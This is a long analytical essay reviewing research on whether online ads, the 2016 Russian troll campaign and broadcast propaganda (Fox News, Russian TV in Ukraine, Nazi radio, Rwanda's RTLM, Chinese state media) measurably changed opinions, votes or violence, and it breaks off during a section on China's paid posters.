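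People the platforms could identify received an average of 754 ad impressions each, or about three a day. Overall turnout did not measurably change. The estimate was a fall of 0.06 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −0.30 to 0.17. Turnout rose by 0.4 points among people a statistical model rated as leaning towards Biden and fell by 0.3 points among those it rated as leaning towards Trump. The 0.7-point gap between the groups was only just statistically significant.

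These estimates understate the effect on people who received the ads, because Facebook could match only about 60% of the target group to its users. If the ads affected nobody else, the changes among the people they reached were about 0.7 and 0.5 points. These are still small changes for 754 impressions, but many of those impressions were weak. Only 53% of the videos played for at least two seconds with at least half of the video visible, and people clicked on about 1% of the promoted news stories.

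The ads also seem to have affected when people voted. They shifted early voting by 1.0 point towards Biden, but election-day voting by 0.3 points towards Trump. Some Biden supporters may have voted earlier than they otherwise would have. Aggarwal and colleagues had not planned this comparison and call it exploratory.

Because ballots are secret, the researchers in this experiment could not see whether the ads changed anyone's choice of candidate. Nobody received an intermediate number of ads, so the results also can't show whether 75 impressions would have worked as well as 754.

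Coppock, Green and Porter (2022), in *Does Digital Advertising Affect Vote Choice?*, tested whether online ads change which candidate people vote for. They randomly assigned ZIP codes in Florida to receive pro-Democratic ads on Facebook and Instagram before the 2018 midterm elections, then compared the actual results. People saw the ads more than 1.1 million times and watched them in full over 100,000 times, but the effect on the Democratic share of the vote was very small.

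Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context, message*, provide evidence that better ads would not have made these campaigns much more persuasive, and that publishing hundreds of different messages is unlikely to produce one that works far better than the rest. Each week during the 2016 US presidential campaign, they randomly assigned people to see current campaign ads, testing 49 ads in 59 experiments with 34,000 people. The effects were small on average, and they stayed small for different senders, audiences, kinds of message and stages of the campaign.

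If no ad is much better than the others, producing many versions and choosing the best one gains little. This applies most directly to professional ads about very famous candidates. It applies less directly to invented scandals, which professional campaigns would mostly avoid, or to people and subjects voters know little about.

### Why an advantage over the opponent may matter more

Television advertising shows how much the second exception can matter. Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw (2022), in *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections*, studied more than 4,500 races between 2000 and 2018, from the presidency down to state treasurer. For each county, they counted how many more ads one party broadcast than the other in the last two months of the campaign.

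Parties don't place their ads at random, so the researchers used two comparisons to isolate the ads' effect. They compared the change in each county's vote between elections with the change in its balance of ads. They also compared neighbouring counties on either side of a boundary between television markets, where similar voters saw different ads because their local stations differed.

One extra broadcast of an ad had two to four times as much effect in races for governor, the Senate and the House of Representatives as in presidential races, and 10 to 19 times as much in other statewide races, such as those for attorney general. Sides and colleagues attribute this mainly to persuasion. Voters know less about candidates for lower offices and hold weaker opinions of them, so an ad can change their minds more easily. If the ads had worked mainly by getting supporters to the polls, they should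 have helped a party's candidates about equally at every level of the ballot.

They measure the difference in advertising between the two sides, not the total number of ads. If both parties double their advertising in an evenly matched race, the difference stays at zero and the predicted result doesn't change.

Sides and colleagues built this assumption into their measure, though, so their results don't show that the difference matters more than the total. The logarithmic curve would point to something else again. Suppose, as a further illustration, that messages from both sides work equally well and follow the same curve. Then

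net shift towards side A = k × ln((1 + a) / (1 + b))

where a and b are the numbers of messages a person has seen from each side, and k is a constant. With 20 messages against 10, the net shift is 0.65k. With 200 against 100, it is 0.69k, which is almost the same even though side A's lead has grown from 10 messages to 100. On this view, the ratio between the two sides matters, and a race in which both sides publish ten times as much mostly cancels out.

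The same formula suggests that an influence operation gains little by joining a crowded debate. Ten more messages for a side that has already reached someone 200 times add 0.05k, while the first ten add 2.4k, or about 49 times as much. According to *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment shows how digital advertising*, even Acronym accounted for only 0.68% of the money spent on Facebook ads for federal races during the campaign, so its ads were a small part of what voters saw. A covert network that repeats what a presidential candidate already says every day therefore adds little with each message. Each exposure would have more effect if the network spread a story that nobody else is telling or attacked a little-known local candidate, but it would then have to find its own audience.

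## Did the Russian troll campaign of 2016 and 2017 change American opinion?

In 2020, showing Americans hundreds of ads each barely changed how many of them voted. Four years earlier, the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a troll farm in St Petersburg, tried to influence a presidential election with posts that most Americans saw much less often, if at all. Researchers know more about this campaign's audience than about most others because Twitter later identified the accounts, and two teams happened to be surveying Twitter users while the trolls were active.

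Yevgeny Prigozhin, a Russian oligarch, funded the Internet Research Agency through his companies. Its employees posed as Americans on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter and other platforms. *Examining the Impact of Internet Research Agency Tweets* (Hendrix, 2023) summarises what the US special counsel Robert Mueller found about them. At first they tried to undermine the US electoral system in general, but by early 2016 they were supporting Donald Trump and attacking Hillary Clinton. One account posed as the Tennessee Republican Party and gained more than 150,000 followers, and several people in Trump's campaign and family cited or retweeted it. The trolls also organised rallies, including one in Houston in May 2016 where protesters and counter-protesters faced each other in the street. So the campaign got at least a few Americans to act, but that doesn't show whether it changed many opinions or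 votes.

### How many people did the posts reach?

Facebook told the US Congress that it had traced about 80,000 Facebook posts, 120,000 Instagram posts and 3,000 ads to the operation, according to Fortune (2017). PBS reports that Facebook estimated 29 million people received the posts directly in their news feeds between January 2015 and August 2017, and that as many as 126 million may have received them after users shared them.

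Twitter (2018) identified 3,841 IRA accounts, which had posted 175,993 tweets during the period it investigated. About 15,000 of the tweets (8.4%) concerned the election. Twitter eventually notified about 1.4 million people that they had interacted with the accounts, for example by following them or liking their tweets.

The figure of 126 million measures potential reach over more than two and a half years. KJRH reported that Facebook did not know how many of those people had seen a post, scrolled past it or not logged in that day. Refinery29 (2017) quotes Facebook's testimony that the posts made up about one in 23,000 items in the news feed. At that rate, someone who scrolled past 100 items a day would come across a Russian post about once every eight months. This average can be misleading, though, because a few people may have received many posts while most received none.

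### Whose feeds were the posts in?

Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) found in *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* that roughly this happened on Twitter. The polling company YouGov surveyed 1,496 American Twitter users in April and October 2016, then asked them after the election how they had voted. The researchers collected eight months of pre-election posts and retweets from every account these people followed, about 1.2 billion in all, and searched them for tweets from accounts on Twitter's list.

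Just 1% of the respondents received 70% of the Russian posts, and 10% received 98%. The researchers found 786,634 posts from foreign influence campaigns in people's feeds, and 86% of the exposures were Russian. These numbers imply roughly the following:

| Respondents | Share of Russian posts | Russian posts per person in eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Most exposed 1% (15 people) | 70% | about 32,000, or 140 a day |
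| Next 9% (135 people) | 28% | about 1,400, or six a day |
| Remaining 90% (1,346 people) | 2% | about 10 |

In the last month of the campaign, when the trolls were most active, respondents' feeds contained an average of about four Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. The median number of Russian posts was zero. Exposure to news media and politicians was also uneven, but much less so. The top 1% of respondents received 24% of the news posts and 37% of the politicians' posts.

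The most exposed people were also the least likely to need persuading. Strong Republicans had about nine times as many Russian posts in their feeds as Democrats or independents. Eady and colleagues checked whether strong Democrats were also heavily exposed, since the trolls might have wanted to put them off Clinton, but found no sign that they were.

About 1% of the IRA's accounts produced 89% of the Russian posts in people's feeds. By election day, 75–80% of the exposure came from retweets, mostly by ordinary accounts that the respondents followed. The campaign's audience therefore depended on a few accounts and the real people who shared their posts, and thousands of tweets from the other accounts added almost nothing to it. *On the Influence of Twitter Trolls during the 2016 US Presidential Election* (2019) also concludes that trolls were not the main reason web and media content went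 viral on Twitter.

Eady and colleagues estimate that 63% of American Twitter users, or about 32 million people, could have seen at least one IRA post. That is a much bigger audience than Spamouflage seems to have had, but most of these people were exposed to very few IRA posts.

### Did people with more Russian posts in their feeds change more?

Eady and colleagues compared each person's answers in April and October to questions about eight issues, such as Trump's proposed wall on the Mexican border, and about general ideology. They also measured polarisation by how far apart people thought Trump and Clinton were on each issue.

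People with more Russian posts in their feeds did not move towards Trump's positions or see the candidates as further apart. The estimated relationships averaged 0.05 standard deviations for people's own positions and 0.06 for polarisation. For 17 of the 18 outcomes, the researchers could rule out effects larger than 0.2 standard deviations.

They estimated that, compared with nobody being exposed, the actual exposure shifted respondents' votes 0.18 percentage points away from Trump, with a 90% interval from 1.15 points away to 0.78 points towards him. Two other measures, one based on survey preferences and one that included abstaining or voting for a third party, gave estimates of 0.4 points away from Trump.

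The slightly negative estimates are not good evidence that the trolls hurt Trump. On the main measure, only people who had preferred Clinton in April could move towards Trump. Strong Republicans, who got most of the Russian posts, mostly preferred him already, so any change they made had to be away from him. Another model that adjusted for people's initial preference gave much the same results.

The other team had looked at a later period. Bail, Guay and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Russian Internet Research Agency's impact on the political attitudes*, surveyed 1,239 Republicans and Democrats in October and November 2017, all of whom used Twitter at least three times a week. The study covered six outcomes:

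- how warmly people felt about the other party
- whether they would mind working or socialising with its members, or having one marry into the family
- where they placed themselves between liberal and conservative
- their opinions on ten political statements
- how many political accounts they followed
- what share of those accounts belonged to their own side

None of the six changed significantly more among people who had interacted with a troll than among people who had not. An interaction could be direct, such as liking a troll's tweet, or indirect, such as following someone who mentioned a troll. About 19% of respondents had interacted with a troll. Among them, trolls accounted for an average of 0.1% of their likes, mentions and retweets.

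Both studies also tested whether greater exposure had a greater effect. Eady and colleagues found that people with more Russian posts in their feeds did not change more. Bail and colleagues used a longer series of surveys, from February 2016 to April 2018, to look separately at people with at least one, two or three interactions. None of these groups had become significantly more polarised in ideology, and the estimates pointed slightly towards less polarisation.

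### How large an effect could the studies have missed?

Bail and colleagues' main analysis had very little statistical power. They had to leave out people who had already interacted with trolls before the first survey, so only 44 people counted as newly exposed, compared with 1,106 who were not. For a simple comparison of two groups,

smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection = 2.8 × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

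where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups and the answer is in standard deviations. Applied to their samples, it gives:

| Comparison | People exposed | Comparison group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interaction, one month in 2017 | 44 | 1,106 | 0.43 |
| At least one interaction, 2016–2018 | 213 | 1,017 | 0.21 |
| At least two interactions | 110 | 1,120 | 0.28 |
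| At least three interactions | 67 | 1,163 | 0.35 |

In Baum and colleagues' marijuana experiment, reading a Fox News article moved people by about 0.14 standard deviations. The main analysis of the troll campaign had less than an even chance of detecting an effect twice that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 standard deviations, it would have needed almost 800 newly exposed people, however large the comparison group was. These figures are approximate because the study's statistical model was more sophisticated than the one used in these calculations.

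Some people in the comparison group had probably seen Russian posts too. Twitter had deleted retweets of IRA messages along with the originals, so Bail and colleagues could not see when someone's friends had retweeted a troll. Eady and colleagues later found that retweets were the main way people came across these posts in 2016. If many in the comparison group had seen them, the difference between the groups would understate any effect. Twitter had also suspended many of the accounts earlier in 2017, which reduced the number active each day from about 300 to 100.

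Eady and colleagues' study is stronger, but it has problems too. They knew which posts could have appeared in a person's feed, but not which ones the person saw. Joshua Tucker, one of the researchers, told Hendrix that this gives a ceiling on exposure. But counting people as exposed to posts they never saw will usually make a real effect look smaller, so the true effect could be larger than the study's estimate. Tucker argues, reasonably, that the measure probably still separated people who saw many posts from people who saw hardly any, because exposure was so concentrated.

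Neither study was an experiment. People chose whom to follow, so those who saw more Russian posts may have differed from others in ways that also affected how their opinions changed. Comparing each person's answers over time accounts for stable differences, such as party loyalty, but not for everything that changed during the campaign. If heavily exposed people were also seeing news that made them less keen on Trump, that news could have hidden an effect of the Russian posts.

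The estimates also depend mostly on the small group who received most of the posts. They suggest that the campaign had little effect on the audience it reached, but they can't show what would have happened if undecided voters had received 140 posts a day.

### Could a small effect have decided the election?

Trump won the Electoral College by a combined margin of about 78,000 votes in three states. He won Michigan by about 0.2 percentage points, Pennsylvania by about 0.7 and Wisconsin by about 0.8, and Clinton needed all three to win the election.

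Eady and colleagues compare their results with the margin in Wisconsin, which they mistakenly call Trump's closest win. The comparison needs two further adjustments. A voter who switches from Clinton to Trump changes the margin by two votes, because she loses one and he gains one. But the study covers only Twitter users, who were about 21% of American adults. Taking the upper end of the interval,

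change in Trump's margin = 2 × 0.78 × 0.21 ≈ 0.33 points

A shift of that size could have decided Michigan, but not Pennsylvania or Wisconsin, so Trump would still have won without it. This assumes that Twitter users were as likely to vote as other people and that the effect was the same in every state. If the effect was more than twice as large in those three states as in the country as a whole, it could have decided all three.

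The Twitter study also leaves out Facebook, which about 3.5 times as many Americans used. If the largest effect that fits the Twitter data had also occurred among Facebook users, it would have moved the margin by about 1.1 points, more than Trump's lead in any of the three states. The study can't rule this out, but there is no evidence that it happened, and the best estimate for Twitter is close to zero.

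I doubt the posts decided the election. A large effect on Facebook would be surprising, since the posts were such a small share of what people saw there, and even professional campaign ads had small effects in presidential races. But the Twitter study does not prove that Russia had no influence, though some people cite it as proof. Tucker has repeatedly made the same point.

### Studies that did find a relationship

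Some studies of the same campaign seem to contradict these results. *Internet Research Agency Twitter activity predicted 2016 U.S. election polls* (Ruck 2019) compared the number of retweets the trolls got with opinion polls over time. Changes in one candidate's poll numbers consistently followed changes in retweets by about a week.

This could mean that the trolls shifted the polls, but retweets also depend on real people's enthusiasm. If a debate or scandal excites a candidate's supporters, they may retweet more that day, while the polls take a week to reflect it. The trolls also reacted to the news, such as Clinton's stumble as she left a 9/11 commemoration.

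Almond, Du and Vogel (2022), in *Reduced trolling on Russian holidays and daily US Presidential election odds*, used Russian public holidays to help separate the effect of trolling from that of American news. The IRA's employees posted about 35% less on those holidays, which are unrelated to American news. If trolling helped Trump, his chances should have been slightly lower on those days. On PredictIt, a betting market open only to Americans, the Republican chance of winning was about 0.9 percentage points lower on Russian holidays, and the Democratic chance was about 0.9 to 1 point higher. US holidays had no such effect.

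This is the most interesting evidence that the trolls had an effect, but I don't find it convincing. It rests on 15 holidays, none of which fell in the last four and a half months of the campaign, even though the trolls were most active on Twitter in the final month. Russia has no public holidays between 12 June and 4 November, and the researchers had to drop 4 November 2016 for lack of data. They also found no effect on stock prices, the general mood of English-language tweets or the odds for the 2020 election.

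The size of the effect is also hard to explain. A trader who bets on an election months away should care about the whole campaign, and one quiet day at a troll farm changes very little of it. Perhaps the trolls influenced the traders directly or affected the day's news. But betting odds are predictions, so the trolls could have moved them without changing anyone's vote. Almond and colleagues did not estimate the effect per tweet, because the holidays could also have reduced trolling on Facebook and by accounts that Twitter never caught.

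*Analyzing Twitter Users' Behavior Before and After Contact* (2020) covered many more users and a longer period than Bail and colleagues did, and found significant changes in people's behavior after an IRA account contacted them. According to Almond and colleagues, these included how often people tweeted and the sentiment of their tweets, but the study did not claim that the contact caused the changes. Trolls may have contacted people who were already becoming more active in politics.

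Serafino, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Suspended accounts align with the Internet Research Agency misinformation campaign*, suggest that researchers have looked at too few accounts. They searched 171 million tweets about the candidates and found a group of suspended accounts that shared content similar to the IRA's and outnumbered the IRA's accounts 60 to 1. Activity by this group "Granger-caused" retweeting by undecided users and weak supporters, which means that the group's past activity helped to predict these users' retweeting beyond what their own past retweeting could predict. Something else may have caused both.

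The study's labels can also mislead. Twitter had suspended the accounts by October 2023, but it could have done so for any violation of its rules, so they were not necessarily Russian or even coordinated. An "undecided" user had posted equal numbers of tweets for Trump and Clinton. A "weak" supporter had not posted unusually many tweets for one side, so someone certain to vote for Trump could be labeled weak for tweeting less. The study measured what people retweeted and did not observe their votes.

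Still, Serafino and colleagues raise a fair concern about the earlier study by Eady and colleagues, which depended on Twitter's list of Russian accounts. Twitter never fully explained how it made that list. If it missed many successful trolls, some people in the study who seemed unexposed were in fact exposed. The studies roughly agree about who the audience was. In Serafino and colleagues' data, about 73% of the users who interacted with IRA accounts were Trump supporters.

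### Did the hacked emails matter more?

In *Cyberwar* (2018), Kathleen Hall Jamieson, a scholar of political communication, makes the best-known case that Russia probably helped to elect Trump. Her argument doesn't depend mainly on the trolls. In an interview with PBS NewsHour, she called the case about them "tentative", because nobody knows whether they reached the right voters in the three decisive states.

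Jamieson puts more weight on the emails that Russian hackers stole from Democrats and passed to WikiLeaks than on the trolls. WikiLeaks published the emails, and American journalists covered them heavily. In *The Effect of Russian Hacking (and Troll Reinforcement) on Press Coverage*, she argues that this changed what Americans saw, heard and read about Clinton from July until election day.

On 7 October 2016, US intelligence and homeland security officials publicly blamed Russia for the hacking, and the press published the *Access Hollywood* tape, on which Trump boasted about groping women. WikiLeaks then began to release emails from Clinton's campaign chairman. In Jamieson's view, the release counterbalanced the tape and drew attention away from the officials' statement. Extracts from Clinton's paid speeches also supported an existing story that she said one thing in public and another in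 private, although Jamieson says some reporters took them out of context.

Jamieson then relies on earlier research to link coverage to votes. She argues that when the balance of messages shifts against a candidate, a few voters do too, and that a few were enough to decide the 2016 election. Sides and colleagues similarly found that candidates won votes by airing more television ads than their opponents. But the effect was much smaller in presidential races than in others, and by October 2016 most voters had been hearing about Clinton's emails and Trump's character for months.

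Sceptics reply that her evidence shows a change in coverage more clearly than a change in votes. Tucker, who accepts that his study does not cover the hacking, told Hendrix that even a big story seen by millions has to be weighed against all the other news those people saw during the campaign. According to *Columbia Journalism Review*, *Network Propaganda*, a 2018 book by Yochai Benkler and others, argues that a right-wing media system built up over decades explains more about the result than Russian agents or any single platform.

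Jamieson's argument about the hacked emails seems stronger than the argument about the trolls, because national news outlets carried the emails to people who had never followed a Russian account. But nobody can observe how voters would have behaved without the emails, and no study has linked individual voters' exposure to them with changes in their votes. Even if she is right, her case is little evidence that publishing propaganda in bulk works, because the emails reached their audience through journalists who wanted to report what the hackers had supplied.

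The trolls may have had more influence after Americans found out about them. Eady and colleagues suggest that the campaign's largest effect may have been to convince Americans that it had succeeded. Tucker worries that four years of talk about Russia swinging the 2016 election made it easier for people to believe Trump's false claims of fraud in 2020. He calls this speculation and does not think the Russians planned it.

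## When has mass propaganda measurably changed behaviour?

The best evidence that propaganda changes what people do comes from radio and television. Some audiences watched or listened to one station for hours a week, and researchers have compared them with similar people who could not receive it or watched less of it. Several of the estimated effects are much larger than those in the studies of online ads and Russian trolls.

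### How the comparisons work

People choose what to watch, so comparing a channel's viewers with everyone else doesn't show how the channel affected them. Gregory Martin, who studies cable news, told the Niskanen Center that Fox News had roughly twice CNN's share of Republican viewers, largely because conservatives pick a conservative channel.

Researchers therefore look for accidents that give similar people different access. A hill may block a radio signal to one village but not to the next. A cable company may put a news channel at number 25 in one town and 65 in another, and people who flick through the channels will stop on it more often in the first town. If the accident has nothing to do with local politics, and affects votes only through the broadcasts, then

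effect per hour watched = difference in votes / difference in hours watched

Researchers often know who lived within range of a broadcast but not who listened. They can then estimate the effect of having access, averaged across everyone in range, from people who listened all day to people who owned no radio.

### Fox News and the order of the channels

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017), in *Bias in Cable News*, used channel numbers to study Fox News. They first checked that the numbers were accidental. Fox did not have better positions in places that had voted Republican in 1996, before it had much of an audience. Its local cable position predicted viewing among cable subscribers but not among satellite subscribers in the same places, who saw a national line-up.

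A typical difference in channel position led households to watch about 2.5 more minutes of Fox News a week. This raised the Republican share of the presidential vote by 0.3 percentage points among the people whose viewing changed. Scaled proportionally, the effect is about 7.2 points for each extra hour a week.

An hour is 24 times as long as 2.5 minutes, though, so the effect may not scale proportionally. Martin and Yurukoglu point out that the people who watch more Fox because of its channel number probably also have weaker political loyalties than most, so an extra hour might affect other viewers less. When they compared only places within the same county, the estimate was similar but its confidence interval included zero.

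They also modelled how people choose channels and how their views then shift towards those of the channels they watch. The model predicts that without Fox on cable, the Republican share of the vote would have been 0.46 points lower in 2000, 3.59 points lower in 2004 and 6.34 points lower in 2008. The predicted effect grew mainly because Fox's audience roughly doubled, and partly because the channel moved to the right. Ali Yurukoglu told the American Economic Association that the swings were larger than the researchers had expected.

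The figure for 2000 is the best supported, because an earlier study that compared towns with and without Fox gives 0.26 to 0.36 points once the researchers correct its data. The later figures depend more on the model. The researchers could not detect an effect of MSNBC on votes, but it had a much smaller audience than Fox and no obvious slant until about 2006.

### Russian television in Ukraine

In 2014, Russian television signals crossed the border into Ukraine. Because of the terrain, some settlements had good reception while neighbouring ones had none. In *Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, Peisakhin and Rozenas (2018) compared how these settlements voted in that year's presidential and parliamentary elections, shortly after Russia annexed Crimea. They also used a survey that asked individuals what they watched, what they thought and how they voted.

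Politicians who opposed the new Ukrainian government received more support in places that could receive Russian television. The survey suggests that the broadcasts changed people's attitudes rather than only getting existing sympathisers to vote. Voters who had backed pro-Russian candidates in the past moved further towards Russia's side, but voters hostile to Russia either stayed where they were or moved away from it.

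The average effect favoured Russia because the border region had long leaned that way. In general,

average effect = s × a − (1 − s) × b

where s is the share of sympathisers in the audience, a is how far they move towards the propagandist, and b is how far everyone else moves away. Suppose that a is 4 points and b is 2. The broadcasts then gain 2.2 points in a region where 70% of people sympathise and lose 0.8 points where only 20% do. If twice as much exposure doubles both movements, it also doubles the loss in the hostile region.

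One weakness of the study is that the effect of the 2014 coverage is hard to separate from that of earlier Russian broadcasts, which had probably crossed the border for years. Places with good reception may already have differed from their neighbours because of what their residents had watched. Years of ordinary programmes may also be part of why sympathetic viewers trusted the news.

### German radio before and after 1933

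German radio allows an unusual comparison because it carried opposite messages within a short time. Under the Weimar Republic, its political news had an anti-Nazi slant. In an early version of their study, Zhuravskaya, Enikolopov and colleagues found that access to radio significantly reduced the Nazi share of the vote between 1930 and 1933. That effect disappeared within a month after the Nazis took control of the radio in 1933.

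The published version, *Radio and the Rise of The Nazis in Prewar Germany* (Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2015), reports that radio then helped the Nazis recruit party members, and later led ordinary citizens to commit anti-Semitic acts and denounce Jews to the authorities. The propaganda worked best where anti-Semitism had historically been strong, and had the opposite effect where it had been weak.

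A lasting difference between places with good and bad reception would not easily explain the reversal of 1933, since the places stayed the same while the broadcasts changed. But a difference that arose in 1933 could explain part of it. The Nazis were arresting and beating their opponents before the March election, and if they did so more in places with good reception, terror would account for some of the apparent effect of radio.

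### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least 500,000 members of the Tutsi minority. The radio station RTLM, which members of the extremist movement had founded the year before, called for the Tutsis' extermination.

*Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) estimates how many people the radio station RTLM drew into the violence. Courts later prosecuted about 77,000 people for violence organised by militias and other groups, and about 433,000 for individual attacks. Yanagizawa-Drott counted the prosecutions in 1,065 villages and used a computer model of the terrain to predict how much of each village could receive RTLM. He compared villages in the same district, adjusting for altitude and distance from the transmitter. Most of the remaining variation in reception comes from whether a hill happened to block the signal.

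Full RTLM coverage was associated with 62–69% more prosecutions than no coverage. Coverage by the state station, Radio Rwanda, which broadcast much less extreme material, had no detectable effect, so radio reception alone doesn't seem to explain the RTLM result.

Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 participants, or 10% of the total, to RTLM. Around 22,000 of them took part in militia violence, 16,000 of those because neighbouring villages had radio coverage. Interviews with killers suggest that the broadcasts won over a few local leaders and militia members, who then went from village to village recruiting others face to face.

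More than half of the 51,000 committed individual violence, and the evidence for them is weaker because the effect on individual violence was significant only at the 10% level. The estimated effect on neighbouring villages is also imprecise, and the low end of its confidence interval is about a quarter of the estimate.

The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed more than 200 perpetrators, most of whom said that radio was not the main reason they joined in. In *Rwanda and RTLM Radio Media Effects*, Straus doubts that RTLM directly started the violence or accounts for most of the mobilisation. A later chapter, *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2019), concludes that radio had "some marginal and conditional effects" and instigated certain attacks, especially around the capital. This disagreement is smaller than it looks, because even if RTLM caused 10% of participation,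 most perpetrators would truthfully say that they had not joined because of the radio.

Another critic, Danning, argues that being able to receive a station is a poor proxy for listening to it, unless researchers know a lot about people's listening habits. *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that 'hate speech' causes violence*, published by the American free-speech group FIRE, introduces Danning's article. Only about 34% of households owned a radio, and no data on RTLM's audience exist. But neighbours could listen together, and counting non-listeners as exposed would tend to hide an effect, as in the 2016 Twitter study. The objection is more serious if the villages that could receive RTLM also differed in some way that made violence more likely. They did not differ on the characteristics that Yanagizawa-Drott could check, such as population density and distance to a main road.

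Even if the estimate is right, it may not measure persuasion in the usual sense. The government and the army backed RTLM. The station told listeners that nobody would punish them for killing Tutsis or taking their property, and that Hutus who refused to take part would count as accomplices of the enemy. The militias and the army did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the campaign. Someone could act on the broadcasts out of greed or fear without believing their claims about Tutsis.

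### Paying people to watch the other side

Researchers can avoid much of the argument about hills and channel numbers by randomly assigning what people watch. In September 2020, David Broockman and Joshua Kalla did this with regular Fox News viewers. According to Columbia Journalism Review (2022), the roughly 800 people they selected reported watching 14 hours of Fox a week, and 92% were Republicans. The researchers randomly chose more than 300 of them and paid them $15 an hour to watch CNN instead. They watched nearly six hours of CNN a week for a month, about 25 hours in total, and took regular quizzes on it.

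PoliSciData's *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* reports that committed partisans learned things from a channel they normally avoided, and that their views became more moderate. Broockman and Kalla told Ayuko Picot in *Priority Theme Spotlight* that one reason is "partisan coverage filtering", in which each network leaves out information that would hurt its own side. A viewer who switches networks therefore comes across facts that the old one rarely mentioned.

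The experiment can't separate the effect of watching more CNN from that of watching less Fox. The quizzes may also have made people pay closer attention than they would at home. Participants had to be paid $15 an hour to watch. Broockman told PolitiFact that partisan media has power partly because "its consumers don't want to watch alternatives".

### Chinese state television in 19 countries

The largest change in opinion comes from a much smaller amount of propaganda. In *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience That the "China Model" is Superior* (2025), Daniel Mattingly and colleagues showed real government videos to people in 19 countries on six continents. According to the news site Domino Theory, one group watched four videos from China's state broadcaster CGTN, another watched four from American government outlets such as Voice of America, a third watched two of each, and a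 control group watched nature videos.

The Diplomat (2024) reports that 54% of people who saw Chinese government videos preferred China's political model to the American one, compared with 16% of the control group. The average viewer went from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. The videos strengthened the belief that the Chinese Communist Party delivers growth, stability and competent leadership. When people saw videos from both governments, the American ones were less persuasive.

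A gap of 38 points is far larger than the effects of campaign ads, but a modest change can move an average across the middle of a scale if it starts nearby. Many participants probably had no firm opinion before the videos, like voters in races for minor offices. They also answered the same questions before and after watching, so some may have guessed what the researchers were looking for. Participants didn't have to act on their new opinions, and part of the change may have faded within days, as the effects of partisan news often do.

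### Why online campaigns rarely match these conditions

Exposure, trust, competition and prior sympathy all differ between the broadcasts and a typical covert campaign:

| | RTLM in Rwanda, 1994 | Fox viewers in the CNN experiment, 2020 | Russian trolls on Twitter, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | The country's most popular station | About 14 hours a week | No posts in the typical user's feed |
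| Trust in the source | Listeners found it credible, unlike the state station | Viewers had chosen the channel | Unfamiliar accounts posing as Americans |
| Rival sources | Few newspapers reached rural areas, and many people couldn't read them | Less than 30 minutes of CNN a month | About 106 posts a day from national news media |
| Prior sympathy | Hutu listeners, after years of ethnic conflict | 92% Republican | Concentrated among strong Republicans |

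Acronym showed 754 anti-Trump ads per person over eight months, which is a lot by online standards. If each ad held someone's attention for ten seconds, that person would have spent about two hours on the ads in total. These Fox viewers spent about that long watching their channel every day.

Trust is harder to measure, but RTLM's promise that killers would go unpunished was believable because the people behind the station controlled the army. An anonymous account spreading the same hatred can't credibly make that promise.

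In Rwanda, the effect of RTLM on violence was about half as large where primary education was one standard deviation higher. Yanagizawa-Drott found a similar pattern for literacy, which suggests that access to newspapers protected people, although education could also have made them more critical of what they heard. In *Media and Political Persuasion*, Enikolopov, Petrova and Zhuravskaya (2011) compared areas of Russia with and without the only national television channel independent of the government. They found that this one competitor cut the government party's vote by 8.9 percentage points in 1999. But competition doesn't always counter propaganda, since the Chinese videos were effective even alongside American ones.

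In both Ukraine and Germany, propaganda was more effective among people who sympathised with it, and those who didn't sometimes moved the other way. In a newspaper article, *When does Russian propaganda work — and when does it backfire?*, Peisakhin and Rozenas warn that Russian broadcasts can push both sides further apart even if they convert nobody. In an American experiment, however, Fox viewers who watched CNN did not become more extreme on average. Martin and Yurukoglu's model also predicts that Fox moves Democrats more than Republicans, but this is weak evidence against backlash because the model assumes that viewers can only move towards a channel. The experiment is better evidence that opponents don't always move further away. Perhaps people resist a hostile foreign power more than a domestic rival, or perhaps the Fox viewers learned a lot from 25 hours of news.

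### What varied was the audience

None of these studies compares a propagandist who produced a lot with one who produced little. Fox broadcast the same programmes to every town, whether the town received it on channel 25 or channel 65. Every Rwandan village within range of RTLM could hear the same broadcasts, and the station had only two transmitters. The Nazis changed the effect of German radio by changing its content. In each case, the researchers could detect an effect because some people received more of the propaganda than others, or received a different message.

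A campaign that publishes ten times as many posts can expect similar results only if the extra posts bring its audience close to a broadcaster's. Broockman and Kalla had to pay people to watch CNN, even though it was already available around the clock.

In Rwanda, propaganda also seems to have had more effect when its audience lived close together. Small increases in RTLM coverage made little difference to militia violence, but participation rose sharply once the signal reached a large share of a village. The confidence intervals are wide, so the threshold may not be real. If it is, people were more willing to join a militia when they knew that their neighbours had heard the same call. An online campaign with just as many readers scattered across a country would not have this effect.

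## Can flooding work by distracting, confusing or setting the agenda?

Most of the studies so far tested whether propaganda changed what people believed or did, but a sponsor may be satisfied with less. A government facing a riot may be content if people talk about something else, and Russia may gain if Americans spend a week discussing whether Ukraine's president owns a yacht. It might even be enough to leave people unsure which news to trust. Flooding, publishing so much that other information is harder to find or notice, could in principle do any of this without persuading anyone of a particular claim.

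### China's paid posters

Journalists and academics long believed that the Chinese government hired people to argue with its critics online. These people were called the "50-cent party" because they were rumoured to earn 50 Chinese cents (about $0.08) per comment. *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2017) analysed the first large collection of posts traced to these people and found that almost none of the posts argued with critics.

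The posts came from a leak in December 2014, when an anonymous blogger published two years of emails from the Internet Propaganda Office of Zhanggong, a district of about 470,000 people in Jiangxi province. Workers had sent copies of their posts to the office to claim credit for them, and the researchers extracted 43,757 posts from the emails. Staff at more than 200 government agencies had written nearly all of them, apparently as part of their jobs, and the emails contain no sign that they were paid per post.

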